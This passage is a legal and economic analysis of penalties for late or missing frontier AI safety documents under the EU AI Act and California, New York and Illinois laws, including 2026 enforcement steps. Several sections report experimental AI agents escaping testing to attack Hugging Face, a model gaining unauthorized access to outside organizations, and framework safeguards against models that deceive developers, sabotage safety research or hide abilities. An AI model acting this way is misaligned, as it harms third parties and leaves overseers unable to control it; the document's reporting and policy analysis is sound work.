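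Article 10 does not define continuing conduct. A missing training summary should qualify, because the provider still has a duty to publish it. A misleading answer to a request is harder to classify. The provider could argue that its conduct ended when it sent the answer, while the Commission could reply that it has still not received the information it asked for. If the provider is right, it could escape a fine once five years have passed since it sent the misleading answer, while a provider that never answered could still be fined.

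Any step in the Commission's investigation restarts the five years. The regulation lists requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. These are only examples, so the Commission could argue that an informal compliance talk restarts the period too, at least if it was part of an investigation.

The Commission can restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, but its power to fine ends after ten years. Suppose a provider completes its overdue technical documentation on 1 June 2027. The Commission then has until 1 June 2032 to fine it for the delay. If the Commission sends a request about the matter on 1 May 2030, the deadline moves to 1 May 2035. Further requests could extend the deadline again, but not beyond 1 June 2037. Only time the case spends before the Court of Justice could extend that final date.

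None of the three state penalty sections sets a deadline for the attorney general to sue or mentions continuing violations. Both points would depend on each state's general rules.

### Can the Commission punish delays from before August 2026?

Providers of new models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only a year later. The Implementing Regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, contains no transitional rule for breaches during the intervening year.

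The Commission's position is strongest if the document was still missing on 2 August 2026. The infringement would have continued after the power to fine took effect, so the Commission can punish at least the later part. The provider could object if the Commission included the earlier months in the length of the infringement.

A provider that released a model in August 2025 and published its training summary in March 2026 is better protected. The Commission could argue that the duty was already binding, that the Act had stated the maximum fine since 2024, and that the delay falls within a five-year limit. The provider would answer that Article 101 did not yet apply, and that EU law generally bars penalties that were not in force when the conduct took place. The provider seems to have the better argument, because legislators gave companies a year without fines, and that year would have achieved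 little if the Commission could fine them afterwards for the same period. If the provider is late again, the Commission could still cite the earlier delay as evidence that the provider knew about the duty.

For models already on the market before August 2025, most documents cannot be late before August 2027.

### On time but incomplete

A company that publishes an incomplete report on launch day is still late, because the report is not a "compliant" document. If a large developer leaves out the risk summaries and adds them a month later, it has missed the deadline by a month.

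The company must also publish the report "clearly and conspicuously". If it puts the report on a page that nothing links to and adds a link three weeks later, the attorney general could argue that the report was three weeks late. When the company revises its framework, it has 30 days to publish both the new text and a justification for the change, so it misses the deadline if it publishes only the text.

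Unfinished tests are a harder case. A large developer must summarize the risk assessments it conducted under its framework and their results. If it releases a model before finishing a test, it has no final result to summarize, so the report may be complete without one. But if the developer promised in its framework to finish that test before release, it has failed to comply with the framework, which is a separate ground for a penalty even if the report is complete.

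Companies have more leeway with incident reports because they can amend them later. Illinois requires the first report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a short, plain description. A company that sends this within 72 hours meets the deadline even if it does not yet know what caused the incident.

In the EU, the chance to repair a file covers only technical faults. A provider that sends a readable file without half of its test results has supplied an incomplete answer, which is a ground for a fine. If it needs more time, it should ask for an extension before the deadline instead of sending a partial answer.

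### A report published 30 days after release

Suppose a large frontier developer with no earlier violations releases a model in the EU and all three states on Monday 1 March 2027. It publishes its transparency report on Wednesday 31 March.

Each of the three attorneys general could sue, even though the report is now online. The company would argue that publishing late is not the same as failing to publish, but it would probably lose. The size of the penalty would then depend on how serious the violation was. If the report was ready on 1 March and an employee forgot to put it online, a court might order a small part of the maximum. It would have reason to order more if the company had held back test results that customers needed to use the model safely.

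In Illinois, the violation would continue after 31 March if the risk summaries were not machine-readable.

| State | Maximum if the delay is one violation | Maximum if each of the 30 days is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $30 million |
| New York | $1 million | $30 million, or $88 million if the higher cap applies from the second day |
| Illinois | $1 million | $30 million, or $88 million if the higher cap applies from the second day |

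The middle column is the realistic one, for a combined maximum of $3 million.

The EU does not require the American transparency report, so the company's liability there depends on which EU documents were late. If the company also waited until 31 March to publish its summary of training content, it broke the AI Act. The Commission could fine the company if it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission would have to impose the fine by 31 March 2032, unless it took a step that restarted the five-year period.

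If the Model Report was the only late document, the company would be much safer. A signatory that sent an interim report at launch and qualified for the code's full extension of 15 business days would have had until 22 March to send the full report. If it sent that report on 31 March, it missed the code's deadline by nine days, but the Commission could not fine it for that alone.

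## What have regulators done so far?

By early December 2026, no regulator appears to have imposed a fine or civil penalty over frontier AI safety documentation. The European Commission has sent requests for information, an early step toward a fine. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI for civil penalties, but over unsafe testing and misleading statements, and the complaint's title page cites older laws instead of SB 53. New York and Illinois cannot penalize anyone under their new laws until 1 January 2027.

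| Date in 2026 | Authority | Step | Fine or civil penalty sought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | European Commission | First requests for information, to more than 30 providers | No |
| September | California attorney general | Formal investigation of OpenAI | No |
| 30 September | California attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI | No |
| By 14 October | European Commission | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped AI agents | No |
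| 16 November | California attorney general | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Yes, under the Unfair Competition Law |
| By 24 November | European Commission | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | No |

### The first EU requests

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Some press accounts give a later date, including Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026), which reports that the Commission sent them on 1 September. That was probably the day the Commission publicly confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing, which the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web describes in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler's date for the sending is more reliable because his firm represents model providers and is likely to have seen the letters.

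More than 30 providers received a request. The Commission expects only about 5 to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk, so most recipients probably make less powerful models.

The AI Office asked about the safety of the most advanced models and about copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler adds. On copyright and transparency, the AI Office concentrated on providers that had stayed out of its voluntary talks and had not published the required summary of their training content.

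The Commission's questions about training summaries are the closest it has come to enforcing the rules against a missing document. It could have opened proceedings at once, but it asked first, as its guidelines had promised. Some of the providers may not be in breach, because summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025 are not due until August 2027. Neither article names the companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many were in breach.

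Mätzler infers from the letters that the AI Office expects providers to have worked out by August whether their models fall under the rules, drafted the documentation, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. He describes the AI Office's approach before then as very cooperative.

### Questions about escaped AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic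 model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews reported this on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office sent them because it considered the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch or came later.

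The Commission then asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes these questions from an article by Maximilian Henning in the news outlet Rapporteur.

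The question about the number of incidents bears on safety documentation because providers of models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents. The Commission should therefore know about every incident that qualified as serious. Either these escapes did not have to be reported, or the Commission suspects that it has not heard about all of them. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission's Scientific Panel of independent experts told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported.

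#### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The companies may have had no duty to report these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened before the models went on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. If he is right, the Commission cannot fine OpenAI for failing to report the Hugging Face attack, however late the company's account of it was.

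A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Scannell has the stronger argument about the attack itself. The exemption ends when a company puts a model on the market by offering it to others, and OpenAI had not offered the experimental models to anyone. The damage in the EU is a good reason to want the Act to apply, but it does not mean that OpenAI had put the models on the market.

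His statement is too broad to describe the whole Act, because a provider may have to notify the Commission under Article 52 while it is still training a model. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell other models in the EU, and Article 55 requires them to manage the systemic risks of those models. The Commission can therefore ask how the companies have changed their security and risk assessments, even if it has no power to punish them for what an unreleased model did.

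A company that accepts Scannell's view could refuse to answer the questions about testing. If the Commission then fined it, the company could ask the Court of Justice to decide whether the Act applies. But refusing would risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover over information the company could supply, so most companies would probably answer while reserving their legal position.

#### Has the Commission gone beyond requests?

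The Commission does not seem to have taken any of the later steps, such as evaluating a model under Article 92 or opening proceedings for a fine. In November, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders asking for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Uuk reports that two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Their appeal suggests that those steps were not yet under way.

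In their letter, the groups also identified a weakness in the requests. The Act's strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and the groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. A provider that understates the computing power behind a model can appear to owe neither an Article 52 notice nor an assessment of systemic risks. If the Commission asks that provider for information, the answer may look complete but be false.

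### GPT-5.3-Codex: did OpenAI break its own rules?

In California, the first accusations under SB 53 came from outside government. In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune).

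The dispute is about a passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company classifies its models' risks and what it will do at each level. Chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity. For models at that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

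OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only if long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, accompanied a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability, citing indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

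The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous.

The allegation is that OpenAI did not comply with its own framework, as SB 53 requires of large frontier developers. OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model, and nobody claimed that either was late.

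SB 53 has no rule on how to read an unclear framework, so a court would have to decide what it means. OpenAI could say that it knows best what it meant. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI wrote the text, that the public relied on it, and that the company could have fixed the wording before the release. The attorney general's argument is more persuasive, because the duty to keep promises would have little force if a company could settle their meaning on launch day.

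If OpenAI's clarification materially changed its framework, the company had 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and a sentence in the report on one model would probably not meet that requirement. OpenAI had nothing more to publish if the clarification only explained what the framework already meant.

A representative of the attorney general's office told Fortune that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

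### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second and simpler accusation in September 2026. OpenAI had published a new document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it undertook to assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

- attacks on computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

For each kind, OpenAI would assign the model a risk tier from one to three, and each tier commits the company to particular safeguards.

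OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published no risk tier for any of them. The models' system cards have no sections for the four kinds of risk. The Midas Project counts at least three violations of SB 53.

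OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements. The company did publish results under the Preparedness Framework, rating GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. This is the highest level and means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself.

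Of the four risks, OpenAI's answer is stronger for cybersecurity than for loss of control. The company can argue that its published cybersecurity results give the public the same information as a tier would. It cannot easily argue this for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. The Hugging Face attack had made loss of control prominent two months earlier.

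OpenAI's statements to Fortune don't make clear whether it assigned the omitted tiers internally. If it never assigned them, it broke the promise in its framework. If it assigned them but didn't publish them, it may have kept the promise, but its transparency reports would be incomplete, because they must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The statute lists loss of control as a catastrophic danger, so that assessment belongs in the report. Harmful manipulation is less clearly a catastrophic risk under California's definition, so OpenAI might be able to leave that tier out.

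The September accusation, about the missing tiers, is stronger than the February one about GPT-5.3-Codex. A court could judge it mainly by comparing the framework with three system cards, whereas the February accusation would require the court to interpret an ambiguous sentence and then decide how independently the model could work. If the court counted one violation for each release, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million for the missing tiers. Adding the tiers now would probably reduce that sum without removing the violations.

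Forlini describes the May document as the framework that SB 53 requires. The law has required a published framework since 1 January, so OpenAI must have relied on something else until May. That was most likely the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project treated as binding in February. If it lacked any of the content that SB 53 prescribes, OpenAI's framework was incomplete for at least four months. Neither Fortune article reports such a complaint.

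Both of the Midas Project's accusations concern OpenAI, so they show little about how punctual other developers are.

### The attorney general's investigation of OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, not the missing risk tiers. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, Bonta said his office was also watching whether AI companies comply with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not include SB 53.

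Bonta also has some influence over OpenAI that he lacks over its competitors. When he approved the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments, including having an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. He may be able to enforce those commitments without relying on SB 53.

California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information, on 30 September. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), says the subpoena was served "yesterday", and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* places the announcement on a Thursday, which was 1 October. The office described the subpoena as part of its investigation of incidents involving OpenAI's models and referred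 in general terms to the industry's compliance with "California laws". According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Bonta wanted more details about the security of the models and the risks they pose.

On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

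SB 53 is absent partly because the Hugging Face attack did not trigger its duty to report incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell below the law's threshold. That fits the statute's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed.

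OpenAI therefore had no deadline. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier, broader bill. Newsom has since published recommendations that include wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The confidential summaries of internal-use risks might have given the state some warning, since experimental agents inside a company's own systems seem close to what the summaries are meant to cover. The public cannot know whether OpenAI's summaries described the danger.

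### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, seeking civil penalties and orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. Barmann (2026) writes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the title of the complaint refers to civil penalties, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

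The title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. It does not cite SB 53. SB 53 could still be the basis for a claim in the case under the Unfair Competition Law, but the penalty would then be at most $2,500 per violation.

Some of California Attorney General Bonta's allegations against OpenAI resemble SB 53's grounds for penalizing developers that make false statements or don't follow their own frameworks. In his office's complaint, he accuses the company of assuring the public that its experiments were strictly controlled when it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. He also alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

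Two features of SB 53 could explain why Bonta put other laws on the title page. Its penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, while the Unfair Competition Law and the law of nuisance let a court order OpenAI to test its models more safely. Its ban on false statements is also narrow. Bonta would have to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, and OpenAI would reply that nobody died and that the damage was far below $1 billion. Under the Unfair Competition Law, showing that the assurances were likely to mislead customers can be enough.

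OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said the company takes the problem seriously and would continue to share information with the attorney general.

Bonta disputes that OpenAI has shared much. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports. SB 53 required OpenAI to report one of these incidents only if it injured someone or involved the kind of deception the law describes.

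In the EU, the Commission could fine a provider just for giving an incomplete answer. In California, if OpenAI resists a subpoena, Attorney General Rob Bonta has to ask a court to enforce it, and the court may accept some of the company's objections.

The lawsuit is the largest action any of the four jurisdictions has taken against a frontier developer, but it does not concern missing safety documentation. Neither of the two laws cited on its title page requires a framework, a transparency report or an incident report. A victory for Bonta would show that the state can punish a company for misleading people about safety, but it would not settle how a court should count missing documents under SB 53 or treat late ones.

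California also has to settle basic questions before it can judge whether a document is complete. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), treats the law as still at the beginning of its implementation. The open questions include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Without an agreed level of detail, the attorney general would find it easier to win a case over a missing framework than over a thin one.

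### New York and Illinois

The payments news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large frontier developers ahead of the RAISE Act's start on 1 January 2027. Under the act, the registration document is the disclosure statement. It is likely to be the first document over which New York can penalize a company, because the $1,000 daily penalty can apply from the day the act takes effect.

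Other penalties will take longer to arise. Transparency reports are due only when a company next releases a model, and the first quarterly summary of internal-use risks should not be due before the spring. The Department of Financial Services can add reporting duties by rule, but no company can break them until the act is in force.

Illinois is likely to start with the disclosure statement as well, because its framework duty does not begin until 2028.

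## Are the penalties large enough to deter large developers?

The state penalties alone are too small to stop one of the biggest developers from deliberately releasing a model before its report is ready. The EU's maximum fine is large enough if companies believe the European Commission would impose a substantial part of it.

### What a company weighs

The economist Gary Becker founded the modern theory of deterrence in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that work, assumes that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and resources on something else. A company that counts only money therefore publishes on time if

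G < p × F + L

G is the company's gain from being late, p is the probability that it will have to pay a penalty, F is the size of that penalty, and L is everything else it expects to lose. The expected penalty is p × F, so a 10% chance of paying $1 million is an expected penalty of $100,000.

A company pays a penalty only if someone notices the missing document, an authority brings a case, and the case succeeds. Suppose everyone can see that a transparency report is missing, the attorney general sues over one in ten missing reports, and four in five of those lawsuits succeed. Then p, the probability of a penalty, is 8%. If the state notices a missing confidential summary only a quarter of the time and the other rates stay the same, p falls to 2%.

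A company that launches a new model a week early gains a week's profit from it, plus any customers who would otherwise have signed with a rival. It would have earned most of the model's revenue even if it had waited. A company with alarming test results gains more, because it can win customers before they read about the problem.

Becker also compared raising the probability of a penalty with raising its size. Doubling either has the same effect on a company that is indifferent to risk, but for one that dislikes risk, raising the penalty deters more than raising its probability by the same percentage. A developer with revenue in the tens of billions has little reason to worry about risk when $1 million is at stake, but might well worry about a small chance of losing $1.5 billion.

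*Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, gives the standard rule that a penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of paying. Companies then pay, on average, for exactly the harm they cause. If a late report does $200,000 of harm and one late company in ten pays, the penalty should be $2 million, so California's maximum of $1 million would be too low.

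### A developer with $50 billion in revenue

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

If the developer's new model adds 2% to revenue, and half of that remains after the cost of running the model, launching a week early is worth about $9.6 million. The table shows the expected penalty for one late document.

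| Penalty | 1% probability | 10% probability | 50% probability | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum, $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| All three states' maximums, $3 million | $30,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| EU fine at 1% of the maximum, $15 million | $150,000 | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| EU maximum, $1.5 billion | $15 million | $150 million | $750 million | $1.5 billion |

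Even if all three states were certain to impose their maximum penalties, the company would still be $6.6 million better off, so more staff for the attorneys general would not make the penalties exceed the gain. If a developer launches in the EU without a document the AI Act requires, such as the summary of training content, the expected fine exceeds the gain once the chance of the maximum fine passes about 0.6%. A fine at 1% of the maximum would have to be 64% likely to offset the gain.

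The state penalties can still deter carelessness. If the report is finished but not yet online, delaying the launch by an hour to publish it costs this developer about $57,000. A 2% chance of paying $3 million has an expected cost of $60,000, so the delay is worthwhile.

A company that commits several violations faces a larger penalty, but it usually gains more too. A company that launches three models without transparency reports and skips two quarterly summaries could owe the three states up to $31 million if courts count violations in the strictest way. Launching three such models a week early would bring in $28.8 million. The penalties would outweigh the gain only if the company thought it had at least a 93% chance of paying the full amount.

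A developer just above $500 million in revenue takes about 17.5 hours to earn $1 million. Under the same assumptions, it gains only $96,000 from launching a week early, so a 10% chance of paying California's maximum is enough to deter it. But a single model can add a much larger share of revenue at a company of that size. If the new model doubles its revenue, the developer gains $4.8 million from launching a week early, and the three states' combined maximum is again too small to deter it. The EU's maximum rises with turnover, so it deters both developers at about the same probability of having to pay it.

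The state laws also give a company little reason to hurry once it has missed the deadline. Polinsky and Shavell use the term "marginal deterrence" for the effect of punishing a worse offence more heavily than a milder one. A court can penalise a longer delay more heavily, but in California only up to $1 million. A developer that already expects to pay close to that sum risks almost no further penalty by delaying another six months.

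### What the largest developers earn

OpenAI is a private company and does not publicly file quarterly results. It told investors that its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its annualized revenue, which projects its current pace of sales over 12 months, was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

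Anthropic published its financial figures because it applied to sell shares to the public. It earned $16.95 billion in the same quarter, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $400 billion for all of 2025, and Meta about $200 billion. Both companies get most of their revenue from advertising.

| Company | Revenue used | Time to earn $1 million | 3% of a year's revenue at that pace |
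|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion annualized, November 2026 | 10.5 minutes | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic | $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 8 minutes | $2 billion |
| Alphabet | About $400 billion in 2025 | 1.3 minutes | $12 billion |
| Meta | About $200 billion in 2025 | 2.6 minutes | $6 billion |

Large developers are growing so fast that the maximum EU fine depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yang Liang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews. The maximum fine would be $138 million based on 2025 revenue and at least $1 billion based on 2026 revenue. If the Commission uses the year before its decision, a company growing this fast would not lower its maximum fine by delaying the case.

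OpenAI's results also suggest that 2% is a low estimate of what a new model can add. Its revenue rose by nearly half in one quarter, or more than $3 billion, and The Information attributes the rise partly to demand for its more recent models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also credits lower prices and AI agents, so the models alone probably added less. If a new model did bring in the full increase each quarter and half was profit, a week's head start would be worth more than $100 million. To deter the company, the EU's maximum fine would then need about an 8% chance of being imposed.

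A company with high revenue may still struggle to pay a fine of 3% of it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A $2 billion fine would hurt such a company far more than a fine of the same share of turnover would hurt Alphabet.

### The case that the state maximums are too low

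Critics of SB 53 have complained about weak enforcement as well as small penalties. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The group also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

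The group is right about the confidential documents, where p is low because outsiders cannot see what is missing. If a quarterly summary takes $50,000 of staff time to write, a developer can expect to save money by skipping it when the chance of paying $1 million is 2%, but not when it is 6%. Better checks would therefore do more good for those documents than a higher maximum. Anyone can see when the public transparency report is missing, so the problem there is that the maximum is too low.

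CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, objected that New York's original maximum penalties were "significantly heavier" than California's. The maximum for a first violation was $10 million, barely more than the example developer would gain by launching one week early. The expected penalty would therefore have exceeded that gain only if the developer was almost certain to pay the full amount.

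A bill proposed by US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner in September 2026 would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A report 30 days late could cost $7.5 million, compared with $3 million in the three states together. However, the illustrative developer gains about $1.4 million from each day of early sales, so it would still profit from launching without the report. The daily penalty would work better after launch, when the developer gains less from withholding a document and could stop the penalty by publishing it.

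Politics explains much of why these penalties are smaller than the sums that would deter large developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. But if companies were already publishing most of the required documents, complying costs them little, and a small penalty may be enough in ordinary cases.

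### What else could a late company lose?

Defenders of modest penalties can point to L, the losses that do not depend on a fine or civil penalty, which could easily exceed $3 million for a large developer.

Lost customers are the most obvious example. According to Yang, half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses, which often check a supplier's legal compliance before they buy. On annual revenue of $50 billion, losing 0.1% of sales to businesses would cost $25 million a year. But there is little sign so far that safety controversies drive customers away. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter when its agents attacked Hugging Face and a watchdog group accused it of breaking SB 53. Sales might have grown faster without those events, but the effect was clearly too small to scare a competitor into meeting its deadlines.

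Investors may exert stronger pressure. Under US securities law, shareholders can sue a company over materially false statements in the documents it files to sell shares. A late transparency report would rarely matter enough to support such a lawsuit by itself. A company that told investors it complied with AI safety laws while knowingly withholding a report would be much more exposed to one. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 0.1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $1.4 billion. This pressure is weaker for OpenAI, which has delayed any listing until 2027.

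Some developers also have formal reasons to consider more than money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore delay a profitable launch to finish a safety report without breaching their duty to shareholders, but the requirement to balance interests is too general to guarantee that they will delay it.

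The risk of losing government contracts could also deter developers. US federal agencies can exclude a contractor whose conduct shows a lack of business integrity. Posting a web page a week late would be very unlikely to qualify, but hiding test results from a state regulator might.

SB 53's maximum penalty does not limit the damages a company may owe if its model injures someone. In a lawsuit, the company may have to hand over internal messages through a process called discovery. An email showing that managers knew the safety report was unfinished could help the victim prove that the company was careless. But a company might quickly pay the attorney general $1 million to keep those messages private, and the small penalty would then help it avoid the larger loss.

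Companies may also fear that bad behaviour will lead to stricter laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. That makes the threat less immediate. A stricter law would also burden every developer, while only the developer with late documentation profits from its early launch, so each company has reason to hope that its competitors will protect the industry's reputation.

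Together, these losses probably deter a well-known developer from openly refusing to publish. They are less likely to deter it from publishing a few days late, which few customers or investors would notice, or from omitting a confidential summary, which customers and investors never see.

### Do modest penalties suit a law about information?

SB 53 grew out of the "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to Ziosi and colleagues, governments don't yet know enough about AI risks to write good detailed rules, but waiting could leave the public exposed. The law is therefore meant to produce evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own safety practices and requiring them to disclose what they find. After working on the report, one of its writers joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI.

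*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also supports this approach. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The right size for a penalty does not follow directly from either argument, but economic theory offers some support for a modest one. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish between punishing harm and punishing an act that makes harm more likely, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank. The penalty for the act can be much smaller than the penalty for the harm, because most substandard tanks never leak. Failing to publish a safety report is similarly an act that may make harm more likely. If it raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in a million, the expected harm is $1,000, while a 1% chance of a $1 million penalty amounts to an expected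 penalty of $10,000.

The answer depends heavily on how much the missing report is assumed to raise the risk. If it raises the chance of the same disaster by one in 10,000, the expected harm is $100,000, and the $1 million maximum is sufficient only if at least one in ten late companies pays it. Nobody knows which estimate of the added risk is closer to the truth, and it must vary enormously between forgetting a contact address and concealing a test for biological weapons.

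Large penalties could also make the documents less useful. If a candid sentence could cost a company $1 billion, its lawyers would remove as much as they could, and the public would learn less about the model. Brookings estimated that California's SB 53 covered only about five to eight companies, so the state can also talk to each one directly when a document is poor.

The weakness in this defence is that the companies with the most to disclose have the most to gain by keeping quiet. A developer whose tests found a serious danger may lose customers by publishing, while one whose tests found nothing worrying loses almost nothing by publishing on time. With a small penalty, most developers could therefore comply while the few reports that matter most go unpublished. Those gaps would be especially damaging for a law meant to generate evidence, because legislators would see mostly reassuring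 documents.

A better design would keep penalties low for honest mistakes and set a much higher maximum for deliberately withholding a document. The state laws already let courts reduce a penalty for a minor violation, but their maximums are too low to deter deliberate withholding.

### Do the laws reward vague promises?

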